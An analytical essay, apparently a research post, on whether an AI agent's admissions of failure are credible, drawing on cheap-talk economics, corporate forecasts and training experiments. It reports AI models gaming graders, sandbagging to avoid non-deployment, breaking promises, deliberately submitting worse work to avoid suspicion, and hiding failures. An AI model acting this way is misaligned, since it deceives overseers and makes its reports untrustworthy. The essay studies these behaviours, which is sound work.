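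A vague report can be credible. Suppose the contractor rates his work on a scale of 0 to 100, calling it "poor" below 30 and "good" above. The client estimates the quality at the middle of the range each word covers, which is 15 for "poor" and 65 for "good". A contractor whose work is worth 30 would like an estimate of 40, which is 25 points from each, so he does not mind which word he uses. He does better with "poor" if his work is worse than that and with "good" if it is better, so neither he nor the client has a reason to change.

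The adverse report is more informative, since "poor" narrows the quality down to a range of 30 points and "good" only to a range of 70. If the contractor's work is worth 10, he would like an estimate of 20, and "poor" gets him much closer to that than "good" would, so the report's credibility doesn't come from hurting him. In this model, no one says anything that is against their interests on balance, so a calculating speaker admits a fault only when they expect to do better by admitting it than by denying it. This makes the premise that the speaker gains nothing larger hard to satisfy. The listener has to work out what the speaker expects to gain, and whether the speaker would expect the same gain if the admission were false.

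Cheap talk conveys less as the speaker's interests move away from the listener's. If the contractor wanted the estimate to be at least 25 points too high, the range for "poor" would shrink to nothing and his reports would be useless. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's 2024 lecture *Cheap Talk*, a speaker can reveal everything when he and the listener want the same thing, but his talk conveys no information when one's gain is exactly the other's loss.

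The result is very different if the contractor can prove the quality of his work. Suppose he wants the highest estimate he can get and has an inspector's certificate stating the exact quality, which he can show or withhold. If every contractor stayed silent, the client would assume a quality of 50, so contractors with better work than that would show their certificates. The client would then assume that the silent ones averaged 25, so everyone above 25 would show theirs too. This would continue until only the very worst had any reason to stay silent. Silence about something the speaker could easily prove is therefore strong evidence that the truth is unfavorable.

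This reasoning works only if the client knows that the certificate exists. An agent that does not mention tests may be hiding bad results or may not have run any. Still, the two approaches together suggest that speakers with an interest in looking good need proof for their good news more than for their bad news.

### Bad news and persuasion

Psychologists have found that people respond to a speaker's interests roughly as the everyday argument recommends. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human* describes a 1966 experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams in which a criminal was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement, a position nobody could suspect him of taking for his own benefit.

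Eagly, Wood and Chaiken studied the reasoning behind such effects in 1978 and showed that people who know a speaker is under pressure to favour one side use that knowledge to work out why the speaker took a position. If the speaker takes the favoured side, people can attribute the position to the pressure. If the speaker takes the opposite side, the facts seem a more likely explanation.

Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, tested how people correct for bias in numerical estimates. In five experiments, participants judged the value of imaginary used cars using estimates from people who had supposedly examined them. These sources were friends of the buyer, friends of the seller or neutral, and they differed in how much they knew about cars. Bias made more difference to the judgments when the source was an expert. Birnbaum and Stegner could predict this with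 a model in which people shift a biased source's estimate up or down before combining it with other information. Someone reasoning this way would lower any estimate from the seller's friend, even one that was already low. Under the everyday argument, they would instead take the low estimate at face value because it goes against the friend's loyalties.

These experiments measure what persuades people, so they cannot show that adverse statements are true more often than favourable ones. Nobody checked whether the criminal was right about law enforcement, which is partly a matter of opinion, and he was not reporting a failure of his own. The imaginary car has no price to compare with the guesses. A proper test needs speakers who report both good and bad news about themselves, listeners who react to it, and a later record of the truth.

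### Good and bad news from companies

Company earnings forecasts nearly meet those conditions. Managers often predict their company's earnings per share before the year ends, and an audited figure comes out later. Researchers call a forecast good news if it is higher than stock analysts expect, and bad news if it is lower. Investors have some reason to distrust good news, because managers may want to raise the share price or keep their jobs.

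Hutton, Miller and Skinner (2003), in *The Role of Supplementary Statements with Management Earnings Forecasts*, compared how the stock market responded to good-news and bad-news forecasts. They sorted the remarks that managers added into "soft talk" and statements about the future that investors could later verify, such as predictions of revenue or expenses. Managers added soft talk to good and bad news about equally often, but they were more likely to add verifiable statements to good news. Bad-news forecasts were always informative to the market, while good-news forecasts were informative only if verifiable statements came with them, much as the disclosure models predict.

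Baginski, Hassell and Kimbrough (2004), in *Why Do Managers Explain Their Earnings Forecasts?*, examined 951 forecasts from 1993 to 1996 and found explanations in 72.4% of them, more often when the news was bad. Some explanations cited the company's own actions, such as cutting costs, and others cited outside causes, such as the weather or a competitor. Only those that cited outside causes gave investors new information. Overall, share prices did worse after forecasts with explanations than after forecasts with similar news but no explanation. Miller, who also worked on the 2003 study, sees two possible reasons. Managers may explain themselves mainly when things are worse than the figure suggests, or investors may take blaming others as a sign of weak management. A developer whose agent blames three failing tests on the old database might likewise wonder whether things are worse than the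 agent reported.

A fall in the share price shows that investors believed the bad news, but not that they were right to, and they may even have overreacted. Michel (2014), in *Stock Market Overreaction to Management Earnings Forecasts*, found that share prices fell by an average of 5.9% around the announcement of a disappointing forecast, after allowing for normal returns, and regained 1.9 percentage points over the next two months.

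Rogers and Stocken (2002), in *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, pointed out that earlier researchers had called bad news more credible because investors and analysts reacted to it more, without establishing that it was any less biased. They tested the accuracy of the news itself by comparing 955 annual forecasts that 600 companies issued between 1996 and 2000 with the earnings the companies later reported. On average, the forecasts came 191 days before the end of the financial year.

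Rogers and Stocken first looked for circumstances that predicted errors in the forecasts. When earnings were hard to predict, and investors would therefore struggle to spot a slanted forecast, companies in financial distress were more optimistic than healthy ones. Companies in industries dominated by a few large firms were more pessimistic than others. The researchers had expected this pessimism because a profitable company may gain more by making its market look unattractive to new competitors than it loses by issuing a gloomy forecast.

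Investors discounted good news from companies whose circumstances suggested that they would exaggerate, but at first they took bad news at face value. This was a mistake, because companies that announced bad news were also, on average, making things sound better than they were. Forecasts were too high by an average of 1.5% of the share price when the news was good and 1.8% when it was bad, a difference that was not statistically significant. For a $40 share, those errors are 60 cents and 72 cents. Over the following weeks, share prices moved in the direction that would correct the predictable errors.

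Stocken told Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's magazine, that much academic work treats bad news as more credible but that he and Rogers considered this "not well-founded". He agreed that investors see it as more credible. His scepticism is justified about the size of the error, but the study does not refute the everyday argument. A company can understate how far its earnings will fall and still be right that they will fall short of analysts' expectations. Rogers and Stocken measured the average error, not how often a bad-news forecast got the direction right, so their figures cannot be used to calculate a likelihood ratio. Forecasts also go wrong because of events no manager could foresee, whereas an agent's final report describes work that is already over.

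The distinction between direction and size applies to the developer's message too. "Three tests fail" may be excellent evidence that something went wrong but poor evidence that only three things did. An agent that tends to avoid admitting failures could report only the ones that are easiest to admit, just as a manager could announce a small shortfall when a large one was coming.

Investors consider a company's record as well as the direction of its news. According to Miller, they respond more strongly to forecasts from companies whose earlier forecasts were accurate, and the managers' credibility may matter more than anything else. With a long enough record of how accurate past forecasts were, a hearer can estimate a and f directly.

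## Whether an AI agent has an interest that an admission could damage

The everyday argument for believing an admission assumes that it damages an interest of the speaker and that the speaker realizes this. Company managers have salaries, shares and reputations, so researchers can work out which forecasts might harm them. It is harder to say what could harm an AI agent. For an agent, "interest" could mean its own welfare or desires, a goal it pursues in the task, a disposition left by past reward, or the interest of the company that built or sells it.

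### Four possible interests

An agent might have experiences that go well or badly for it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes it as plausible but highly uncertain that AI systems are conscious. It mentions Claude models that express joy after completing a difficult debugging task, and Google's Gemini models, which sometimes express extreme distress when they struggle with code. A model trained on human writing might well produce such words without feeling anything. Even if the distress is real, it seems to come from the failure, so admitting the failure wouldn't make it worse unless the agent also minds being seen to fail or dreads what happens next.

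There is better evidence that models have something like preferences. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose the model's next task. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, one of the tasks it most prefers, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply, one of those it least prefers. Asked only to continue the user's message, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Before its training as an assistant, the same model typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances. But preferring one task to another doesn't show that a model minds people knowing about its failures.

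An agent may also pursue a goal within the task. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines a motivation as a pattern that favours whatever actions the AI believes will lead to some result. This definition is only a tool for predicting behaviour and doesn't imply that the program has anything like a wish. Whether an admission could damage the agent's interest then depends on its goal. If the agent is trying to get the developer's database migrated, telling her that three tests fail may help, because she might know how to fix them, but if it is trying to have its work accepted, the same message could defeat that goal. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* lists the pursuit of apparent success among several motives that could lead a model to exploit flaws in its grading.

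If reports of failure tended to score badly in training, the model now makes fewer of them, and it doesn't need a goal to behave this way. Any penalty was applied during training, so making another such report does the model no harm.

The company can lose customers and reputation when its agent admits failures. But the company doesn't write the report, so its interest can affect the wording only through the agent's training and instructions. *LLMs roleplay characters* says most major AI companies want an assistant that is truthful but also "completely unwilling to say things that are bad for the company's PR". Those aims conflict whenever the truth is embarrassing. Yet it isn't obvious that an admission harms the company at all, because the company also suffers if customers later discover failures its agents concealed, and a company that charges by usage may earn more when an agent admits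 a failure and tries again.

### The timing objection

Models receive reward during training. After release, a model's weights normally stay fixed while it works for customers, so an agent neither gains nor loses reward by telling the developer that three tests fail. Like McCormick's man who called the promissory note a forgery, a deployed agent usually has nothing to lose when it speaks, so its admission is not against its interest in the legal sense.

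An agent's admission of failure can be credible even if the agent has nothing to lose by making it. The likelihood ratio of an admission, a / f, depends only on how often the agent reports failure after failing (a) and after succeeding (f), whatever produced those rates. A smoke alarm loses nothing by going off, but people take it seriously because its makers adjusted it so that it seldom sounds without smoke. Training could similarly produce an agent that seldom reports failure after a success.

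This reply is sound, but it is harder to apply than the everyday argument. Anyone can see that a confession to theft may hurt the person who makes it, whereas nobody can tell from an agent's message how training scored similar messages. Training also may not have made admissions more credible. An outcome reward that ignores the report does not directly discourage false admissions. A grader that reads the report and scores bad news lower may discourage true admissions as much as false ones, which makes the remaining admissions no more credible. Researchers have retrained models to see how such penalties affect their admissions.

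### Do models want reward?

The timing objection would be much weaker if models learned to want reward and kept wanting it after training. Such a model might treat any user as a possible grader.

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that we should not assume an agent trained with reward wants reward. In training, reward is a number that determines which computations the procedure strengthens, although the word suggests something pleasant that an agent tries to get. If a robot scores well for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever led it to do so, such as a tendency to grab rubbish when it sees some. The robot need not think about the score. Selecting for reward also doesn't guarantee a desire for it, just as evolution selected humans for passing on their genes without making that their main aim in life. On this view, an agent trained to pass tests has habits that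 lead to passing tests, and it may not care whether an admission would lower its score.

Critics replied that a model that understands its situation well will score higher by doing whatever it expects to earn reward than by simply trying to complete the task, at least where the two differ. Training should therefore favour models that think about reward.

They also pointed out that a training procedure with no concept of wanting can produce a program that pursues reward. Suppose a simple network learns to choose between two levers when only the left one gives a reward. If the reward moves to the right lever after training ends, the network keeps choosing the left. A network that also receives a record of its recent rewards, and that was trained with such switches, might choose the left lever five more times, get nothing, and then change to the right without further training. This second network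 responds to current rewards instead of just following a habit, so an agent like it could have something to lose when it reports.

Turner has since accepted that reinforcement learning could strengthen a language model's thoughts about reward, because the model has already read about reward before that training begins. But Turner still distinguishes finding an unintended way to pass a test, which models often do, from pursuing the score for its own sake. An Anthropic experiment led a Claude model by stages towards altering its own reward function, and the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

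Evidence from 2026 suggests that training can at least make models more attentive to graders. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), OpenAI examined versions of its o3 model saved during training, before any safety training. As training went on, the reasoning that o3 writes out before acting referred more often to how someone might grade or monitor the task, and the model more often searched its surroundings for a grader. In one test, it considered what to tell a safety board "to maximize final reward". In the online discussion *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptic objected to treating this as a special kind of reasoning, arguing that any capable model will consider where its input might have come from.

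A stronger test changes what a model believes about the grader and checks whether its behaviour changes too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using early and late versions of o3 from the same training run. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

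| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In one run, the late version considered explaining that it could not complete the task. It worked out that the grader's tests would then fail, so it made the promise and broke it. The model withheld an admission of failure because it expected the admission to score badly, which is very close to what the everyday argument requires. The pattern also appeared in matters unrelated to honesty. When Højmark and colleagues gave the grader and other authorities opposite preferences about harmless matters of coding style, the model again sided with the grader more as training progressed.

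These were unfinished models without safety training, and the experiment cannot show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or seeks it for some further purpose. OpenAI also found little sign of such reasoning in ordinary use, with reviewers confirming it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. The true rates may be higher, since a model can take account of a grader without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

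Good scores in training don't show what motivates a model. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains that a model that seeks reward, one that cooperates to gain power later, and one with a collection of narrow habits could all score equally well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal, but argues that several similar goals are plausible for the same reason.

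### Admissions as part of a role

Marks and colleagues offer an account that depends less on the model's motives. They suggest that a language model learns from its training text to write as many characters, and that later training refines one of them, called the Assistant. When a user talks to Claude, the model writes roughly what it predicts the Assistant would say, much as a novelist writes dialogue.

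On this account, an admission of failure is what a conscientious assistant would say at that point in the conversation. Any contrition is part of the role and need not be the model's own. Playing the role can even lead a model to confess to something that never happened. Marks and colleagues mention that o3 sometimes described running code on its own MacBook Pro and making mistakes on it, such as failing to copy out a number split across two lines on the screen. o3 has no laptop, but a human programmer could easily make that mistake.

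An AI agent's admissions could still be informative if it plays the role of a person with something to lose. Much of the text that models learn from was written by people who had something to lose and seldom confessed to failures that hadn't happened. A model that imitates them might learn their reluctance to confess without having their interests. For its admissions to be informative, it would also have to learn their habit of checking the facts before confessing, which is harder to learn from text because most of the checking is never written down.

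Training may also affect how honest the Assistant character is. If a developer wants an assistant to keep its instructions secret, Marks and colleagues recommend training it to reply that it can't reveal them. They predict that training it to deny knowing them would make the Assistant character more willing to lie in general. By the same reasoning, a model rewarded in training for false reports of success might learn to play a dishonest character, whose admissions would also deserve less trust.

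It is unclear how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the model simulates the character and has no goals of its own, so understanding the Assistant is enough to predict what the model will do. At the other, the model has alien goals and only plays the Assistant, so even an admission that sounds sincere might serve a goal the character does not have.

### Three hard cases

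Suppose the agent's instructions warn that the company shuts down agents that make errors. The agent can now foresee that an admission could lead to shutdown, and this may affect its report even if it doesn't fear death. OpenAI found that threats like this can change behaviour. In one test, o3 learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above a certain level on a set of questions. The finished model deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of runs, apparently in part to avoid that consequence. If an agent threatened with shutdown admits an error anyway, the developer can probably rule out that it is lying to save itself. But the developer also needs to know which result the threat discourages, because in the o3 test the model could avoid the threatened consequence by doing poorly.

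If the instructions promise a reward for honesty, and the agent believes the promise and wants the reward, an admission is no longer against its interest. The admission's credibility then depends on whether the agent expects the reward for accurate reports or for any confession. The fall in broken promises to 9% suggests that a belief about rewards for honesty can have a large effect, but a line in the instructions might not create that belief. Højmark and colleagues used invented documents partly because a capable model may suspect a test when its prompt states what the grader wants. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 suspected a test and wrote its code the way the user preferred.

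In the last case, the company that sells the agent also sold the developer her new database, and the agent reports that a fault in that database made the migration fail. If the company trained the agent to protect its products, this report is more credible for going against that training, just as a low estimate of a car's value is more credible when it comes from the seller's friend. The developer is unlikely to know whether the company did so. Højmark and colleagues give some reason to doubt that a company's wishes affect an agent's behavior much unless they enter the grading, since late versions of o3 tended to follow the grader even when OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the opposite.

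The report about the database could also harm the company and help the agent. An agent that wants its work accepted would do better to blame the database than to admit a mistake in its own code. Reginald Harris similarly had little to lose by saying that the cocaine was Williamson's. The developer would have to ask whose interest the report damages before treating it as more credible.

### Which interest can support the argument

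An agent's goal in the task is closest to the kind of interest the everyday argument depends on, because the agent can predict while writing the report that an admission could damage that goal. The o3 experiments show that some models behave as if they have such a goal. But the developer cannot tell from the message whether her agent is one of them, and a model may take graders into account in one kind of task but not in another. The evidence about welfare is too uncertain to strengthen the argument, and the company's interest matters only if it has shaped the agent's training or instructions.

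A disposition left by past reward can support the conclusion without the first two premises, provided the agent reports failure much more often when it has failed than when it has succeeded, which can be measured. The developer therefore has good reason to believe the message about three failing tests if agents trained like hers rarely report a failure that did not happen. The idea that the agent had something to lose gives her little reason to believe it.

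## How training that penalises failure changes what agents admit

Training shapes how often an agent admits real failures and how often it reports failures that did not happen. A penalty for failure can discourage honest reports in two ways. If the grader can be fooled, a false report of success may score better than an admission. If the grader tests the work itself and cannot be fooled, lying gains nothing, but the penalty for failing can still make the agent less likely to write the admission that accompanied the failure.

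Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward work that looks finished without reliably distinguishing it from work that is finished. They point to developers' choices about what evidence the grader can inspect and whether it scores a run as a whole or in parts. A grader that sees little evidence is easier to fool, and a single score for the whole run applies any penalty to everything the agent wrote.

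### When a false report of success pays

Suppose the database migration is a training exercise, and the agent knows that three tests fail. A grader reads the agent's report and may check it. A false report of success earns 1 point if the grader accepts it and loses p points if the grader catches it, which happens with probability q. An admission earns r points. The false report earns (1 − q) − qp on average, so it pays better than the admission when:

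(1 − q) − qp > r

This is the same as q < (1 − r) / (1 + p). The right-hand side is the share of false reports a grader has to catch before lying no longer raises the agent's expected reward.

| Penalty if caught (p) | Reward for admitting (r) | False success pays if the grader catches fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 40% |
| 3 | 0 | 25% |

The first row describes an outcome reward whose verifier makes mistakes. A caught lie and an honest admission both score 0, so the agent loses nothing by falsely claiming success and gains whenever the verifier misses the lie. With a penalty of 1 for a caught lie, the verifier has to catch half of the false reports before admitting failure scores as well on average as lying. A small reward for admitting failure lowers that to 40%.

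Training makes higher-scoring reports more probable, so the agent does not have to work out which reports will score well. But some models consider whether anyone will catch them. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic in which a Claude Mythos model gained access to the correct answers without permission. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

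Early research on fooled graders studied people, because developers train many models partly on human ratings. Smyth and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lang and others that this training can lead people to overrate a model's success when they see only part of its work. Wen and others reported that such training can make wrong answers more persuasive, although *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) mentions a later critique of how that experiment set up its reward.

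Many graders are now language models, which can also be fooled. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer science questions while a larger model scored each answer against a list of criteria. One small model increasingly just claimed that its answers were correct and complete. When asked for a derivation in statistical physics, it wrote "The response meets the rubric criteria" and got full marks. By step 600 of training, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of its answers. When the researchers told the grader to give no credit for bare claims, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Another model, which they had prepared differently before the same training, wrote such phrases in only 1.7% of its answers, so training with a grader that can be fooled does not always produce this habit.

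*Honesty Is a Race* tested when training leads models to bluff. In one task, a model had to say whether a program was correct. Answering "correct" always earned a fixed reward, without a check. Answering "buggy" could earn more, but only if the model also supplied an input that made the program fail. Calling a buggy program correct was therefore a safe lie, while trying to expose the bug was a gamble. The paper predicted that models would stay honest if attempting the honest answer earned more reward on average than bluffing. Across seven combinations of models and tasks, no run that met this condition ended in general bluffing, but runs that fell well short of it usually did. In a logic puzzle task, some runs that fell just short recovered because the model got better at proving the honest answer before it stopped trying.

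These models were judging other people's programs, not their own work, but the incentive is the same. The experiment also shows that too large a reward for the unwelcome answer can lead models to give it when it is false. When the average reward for the honest gamble was three times the reward for the lie, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. An agent with that habit would have a high false-admission rate, so its admissions would deserve less weight.

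### Guessing when unsure

So far the agent has known that it failed. Often it will be unsure, and then even a perfect checker can discourage admissions. Let s be the probability that the agent's work is good, and suppose the grader always accepts good work. A report of success then earns, on average:

1 − (1 − s)q(1 + p)

If the checker catches every false claim (q = 1) but does not penalise them (p = 0), this comes to s. An admission earns nothing, so the agent does better by claiming success even if its work has only a 1% chance of being good.

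*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about factual questions. It compares language models to students taking an exam that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one. If two models know the same facts, but one says "I don't know" when unsure and the other guesses, the one that guesses scores higher. A later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), proves that declining to answer is never the best choice under right-or-wrong scoring, whatever the model believes about the answer.

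In the *Nature* paper's example, OpenAI's o4-mini got more than three quarters of 4,326 factual questions wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. The paper also examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and not much. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so the scores can favour guessing even when nobody uses them directly as a reward.

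The traditional remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses p points and a blank scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above p / (1 + p), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, so that the model can use it to decide when to guess. They tested this on four leading models of late 2025, with and without a precaution in which the model answers twice and declines if its two answers disagree. For GPT-5, the precaution cut accuracy from 49% to 42%, which would put off a developer who looked only at accuracy, but it raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.28 when each error lost a point. Without the precaution, all four models were so overconfident that at penalties of 3 and 9 they would have scored higher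 by never answering, even though the questions stated the penalty.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that gave an expression of uncertainty the same score as a correct answer. After training with this reward, a model that had rarely declined to answer declined 55.2% of the questions in one test, mostly those it would have got wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

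A penalty for errors can also be so heavy that a model stops answering questions it could get right. In *Honesty Is a Race*, a small model could solve about 70% of a set of school mathematics problems, but with a penalty of roughly 9 points for a wrong answer, it learned to say "I don't know" to almost all of them.

A model that says "I don't know" usually cannot look up the answer, whereas an agent can often check its own work. An agent that has seen three tests fail has no chance of passing a perfect checker by luck, so a false report of success and an admission of failure earn the same reward. Training with such a checker might therefore not change how candid the agent is.

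### How blame reaches the admission

Whether training discourages admissions of failure depends on how it assigns credit. In GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, the model answers each problem several times, and training compares each answer's score with the group's average. If three of eight answers are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.375. Each correct answer is 0.625 above the average, so training makes every word in it more probable. Each wrong answer is 0.375 below, so training makes every word in it less probable, including any words that admit the failure.

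A wrong answer that hides the failure gets the same blame as one that admits it. But its closing words may be much like those of a correct answer, and correct answers get credit. If two of the five wrong answers end with an admission and the other three simply state a result, as the three correct answers do, the admissions get 2 × 0.375 = 0.75 of blame and no credit. The plain endings get 3 × 0.375 = 1.125 of blame but also 3 × 0.625 = 1.875 of credit, for a net gain of 0.75. Training therefore pushes the model towards ending with a plain result, although nobody intended to penalise candour.

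This push depends on the model treating the end of a failed attempt much like the end of a successful one. If the model distinguished them perfectly, rewarding plain endings after success would not make plain endings more likely after failure. Training would then penalise admitting and not admitting in proportion to how often the model did each, so on average neither would become more common relative to the other. In a particular run, which one gained would depend largely on chance.

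The same method could also encourage false admissions. If one of the three correct answers came with a mistaken remark that the attempt had failed, that remark would get 0.625 of credit. So even with a perfect checker, training could in principle suppress true admissions and reinforce false ones. That would hurt the credibility of admissions more than the penalty in the earlier five-setting table, which suppressed only true ones. How much this matters depends on how common false admissions are to begin with.

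### Twenty trainings of the same model

Feng and colleagues, at Stanford University and Anthropic, measured how this kind of training changes admissions of failure. In their main task, Countdown, a model must combine four numbers arithmetically, using each once, to reach a target. They first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 865 correct solutions and 135 failed searches that ended with an accurate report of failure. They then trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, using groups of eight answers and rewarding only correct solutions. They did this 20 times, changing only the random seed.

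After each run, the researchers measured the admission rate, the share of wrong answers in which the model admitted it had failed. The 20 resulting models solved similar shares of the test problems, from 34.0% to 49.0%, but their admission rates ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%. The researchers had chosen these problems because, before the training, the model had failed them and said so. On 80 other problems, admission rates still ranged from 12% to 88%.

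The pattern held, more or less, for other models and for a second task, finding the shortest path through a small grid.

| Model and task | Times trained | Failures admitted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 25.7–90.3% | 34.0–49.0% |
| OLMo-2-1B, Countdown | 20 | 7.2–90.3% | 37.5–49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 0–98.6% | 46–61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 19 | 0–77.0% | 15.0–56.1% |
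| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Countdown | 8 | 5.6–62.8% | 30.2–61.9% |

The largest model was only instructed to report failure, not specially trained to do so. Its solve rate also varied a lot, as did the 7B model's, so these two results are less striking. Small trials with some other models, including Gemma and Phi, showed a smaller spread. All of these models are far smaller than the ones companies sell as agents, and a number puzzle is much simpler than a database migration.

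Using another method of classifying the answers, Feng and colleagues found that the 20 small models admitted between 37% and 91% of their failures. About 1.5% of correct answers also looked like admissions, though some of these may be classification errors. This false-admission rate varied from 0 to 5.2% between runs, but if it were 1.5% for every run, an admission would have a likelihood ratio of about 25 from the least candid model and 61 from the most candid. Either would be strong evidence of failure. An answer without an admission would be evidence of success, with a ratio of only 1.6 from the least candid model and 11 from the most candid. Uneven training therefore matters most when the agent reports no problem. Comparing how many problems the models solve would not show a developer which ones are less candid, because solve rates and admission rates were essentially unrelated.

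### Blame or chance?

The penalty from a group's score seems an obvious reason for agents to admit failure less often. The researchers checked 517 groups in which it could affect a report of failure, and it counted against the report in all of them, as the arithmetic guarantees whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers. To test whether the penalty changed behaviour, they exempted the words of the report from it in three pairs of runs. The admission rate rose by 19 percentage points on average.

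Larger experiments did not confirm this gain. Two further Countdown experiments, with 15 and 20 pairs of runs, showed average gains of about 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. An experiment with 20 pairs on the shortest-path task showed no gain. Removing the blame for failure altogether did not make the runs more alike either, and it lowered the solve rate by about 6 points.

Training also did not reduce admissions consistently. Before training, the model admitted 67.7% of its failures on the main test. After 300 steps, the average was 62.8%, with ten runs above the starting rate and ten below. If penalising failure steadily reduced admissions, the rate should have fallen in most runs.

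The experiments do show that chance can greatly change the admission rate. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Feng and colleagues changed only how the computer divided each batch of answers for processing, which can affect the rounding but not the mathematics. Across six ways of dividing the batches, the final admission rate ranged from 18.6% to 84.8%, while the solve rate stayed between 32.7% and 46.3%. Repeating a run with the same settings gave exactly the same result.

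The runs could also diverge late in training. The researchers saved a model halfway through training and continued from there ten times, with different random choices each time. In the most extreme of eight such tests, the final admission rates ranged from 11.2% to 88.0%. In most of the other tests, the runs diverged much less.

Other habits drift in the same way. In another experiment, the researchers taught the model to write "Thanks for the question." in half of its training examples, whether or not the answer was correct. After reinforcement learning, some models had stopped writing it and others wrote it 90% of the time. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the phrase should appear, 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly. Because the phrase has nothing to do with failure, the result shows that a model can lose a habit the reward ignores without having a motive to conceal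 anything.

This suggests that training with a reliable checker may leave candour to chance rather than teach models to hide their failures. Longer training could change this. Feng and colleagues continued three of the small models to 600 steps, and by the main measure they then admitted 3.9%, 0% and 0% of their failures. By a broader measure that also counted other ways of admitting failure, they admitted between 10% and 22%. Five larger models still ranged from 0% to 91.8% at 600 steps. These are too few runs to show whether admissions generally become rarer with more training or some models just change their wording.

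### Keeping the model close to its starting point

Feng and colleagues reduced the variation with reference anchoring, which penalised the model for moving away from the word probabilities of a frozen copy made before reinforcement learning. They applied this penalty only to wrong answers in the correct format, so the model could change more freely when it wrote correct answers.

For the small model on Countdown, anchoring cut the standard deviation of the admission rate across runs from 18.9 percentage points to 8.9, but it also lowered the solve rate by about 6 points. On the shortest-path task, it cut the variation by about 70% and lowered the solve rate by about 8 points. Part of the reduction in variation on Countdown, perhaps about half, came from slower learning, because unanchored models from earlier in training that solved about as many problems as the anchored ones had a standard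 deviation of 13.9 points.

The results were better for the 7B model. Without anchoring, it admitted 52% of its failures on average by the broader measure, presented 27% as successes and did not mention the other 21%. With anchoring, it admitted 84%, presented 14% as successes and did not mention 2%. The share of problems it solved also rose by about 7 percentage points. One model on one task is too little evidence to conclude that anchoring has no downside for larger models.

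Anchoring only the last part of a failed answer, where the admission would appear, had no detectable effect. Nearly all the benefit came from anchoring the failed reasoning before it. The model has to change that reasoning to get better at the task, which may explain why anchoring hurt the small model's performance.

Anchoring preserves the starting model's habits, so it suits a model that already admits most of its failures but would do little for one that seldom does. Rewarding admissions directly is a more obvious remedy, but it cannot reinforce admissions that the model has stopped writing altogether.

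### Hidden or unnoticed?

A low admission rate may mean that an agent hides its failures or that it does not notice them. To try to tell which, Feng and colleagues interrupted the small model at the end of failed attempts. Telling it that the verifier had found the attempt incorrect did not consistently produce more admissions. Supplying the first two words of an admission raised the rate by 14 percentage points compared with inserting only a paragraph break.

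This suggests that the model stayed silent more because it had trouble starting the admission than because it lacked evidence of failure. But a model given the first words of an admission may complete the sentence whether or not it noticed anything wrong. Feng and colleagues leave open whether the silent models had recognised their failures.

*Honesty Is a Race* has more direct evidence of hidden knowledge. Some of its models had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a set of rules, and had learned to claim that it did even when it did not. Before this training, the researchers had fitted a simple classifier to the models' internal activity. After the training, when given one case where the conclusion followed and one where it did not, the classifier still ranked the two correctly 92% to 99% of the time. The models had therefore kept information that distinguished true answers from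 false ones, although they no longer reported it. But a researcher's ability to extract information from a model does not show that the model uses it when it writes.

Agents doing longer tasks often seem not to notice their errors. *AgentPerturb* (2026) interfered with the information that agents received and examined 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a task that it had completed without the interference. In 27 of them, nothing in the agent's written reasoning or actions indicated that a value or conclusion might be wrong. In two, the agent briefly expressed doubt, and in one it stated a problem and stopped. A model can notice an error without writing it down, but deliberate concealment seems unlikely in most of these cases.

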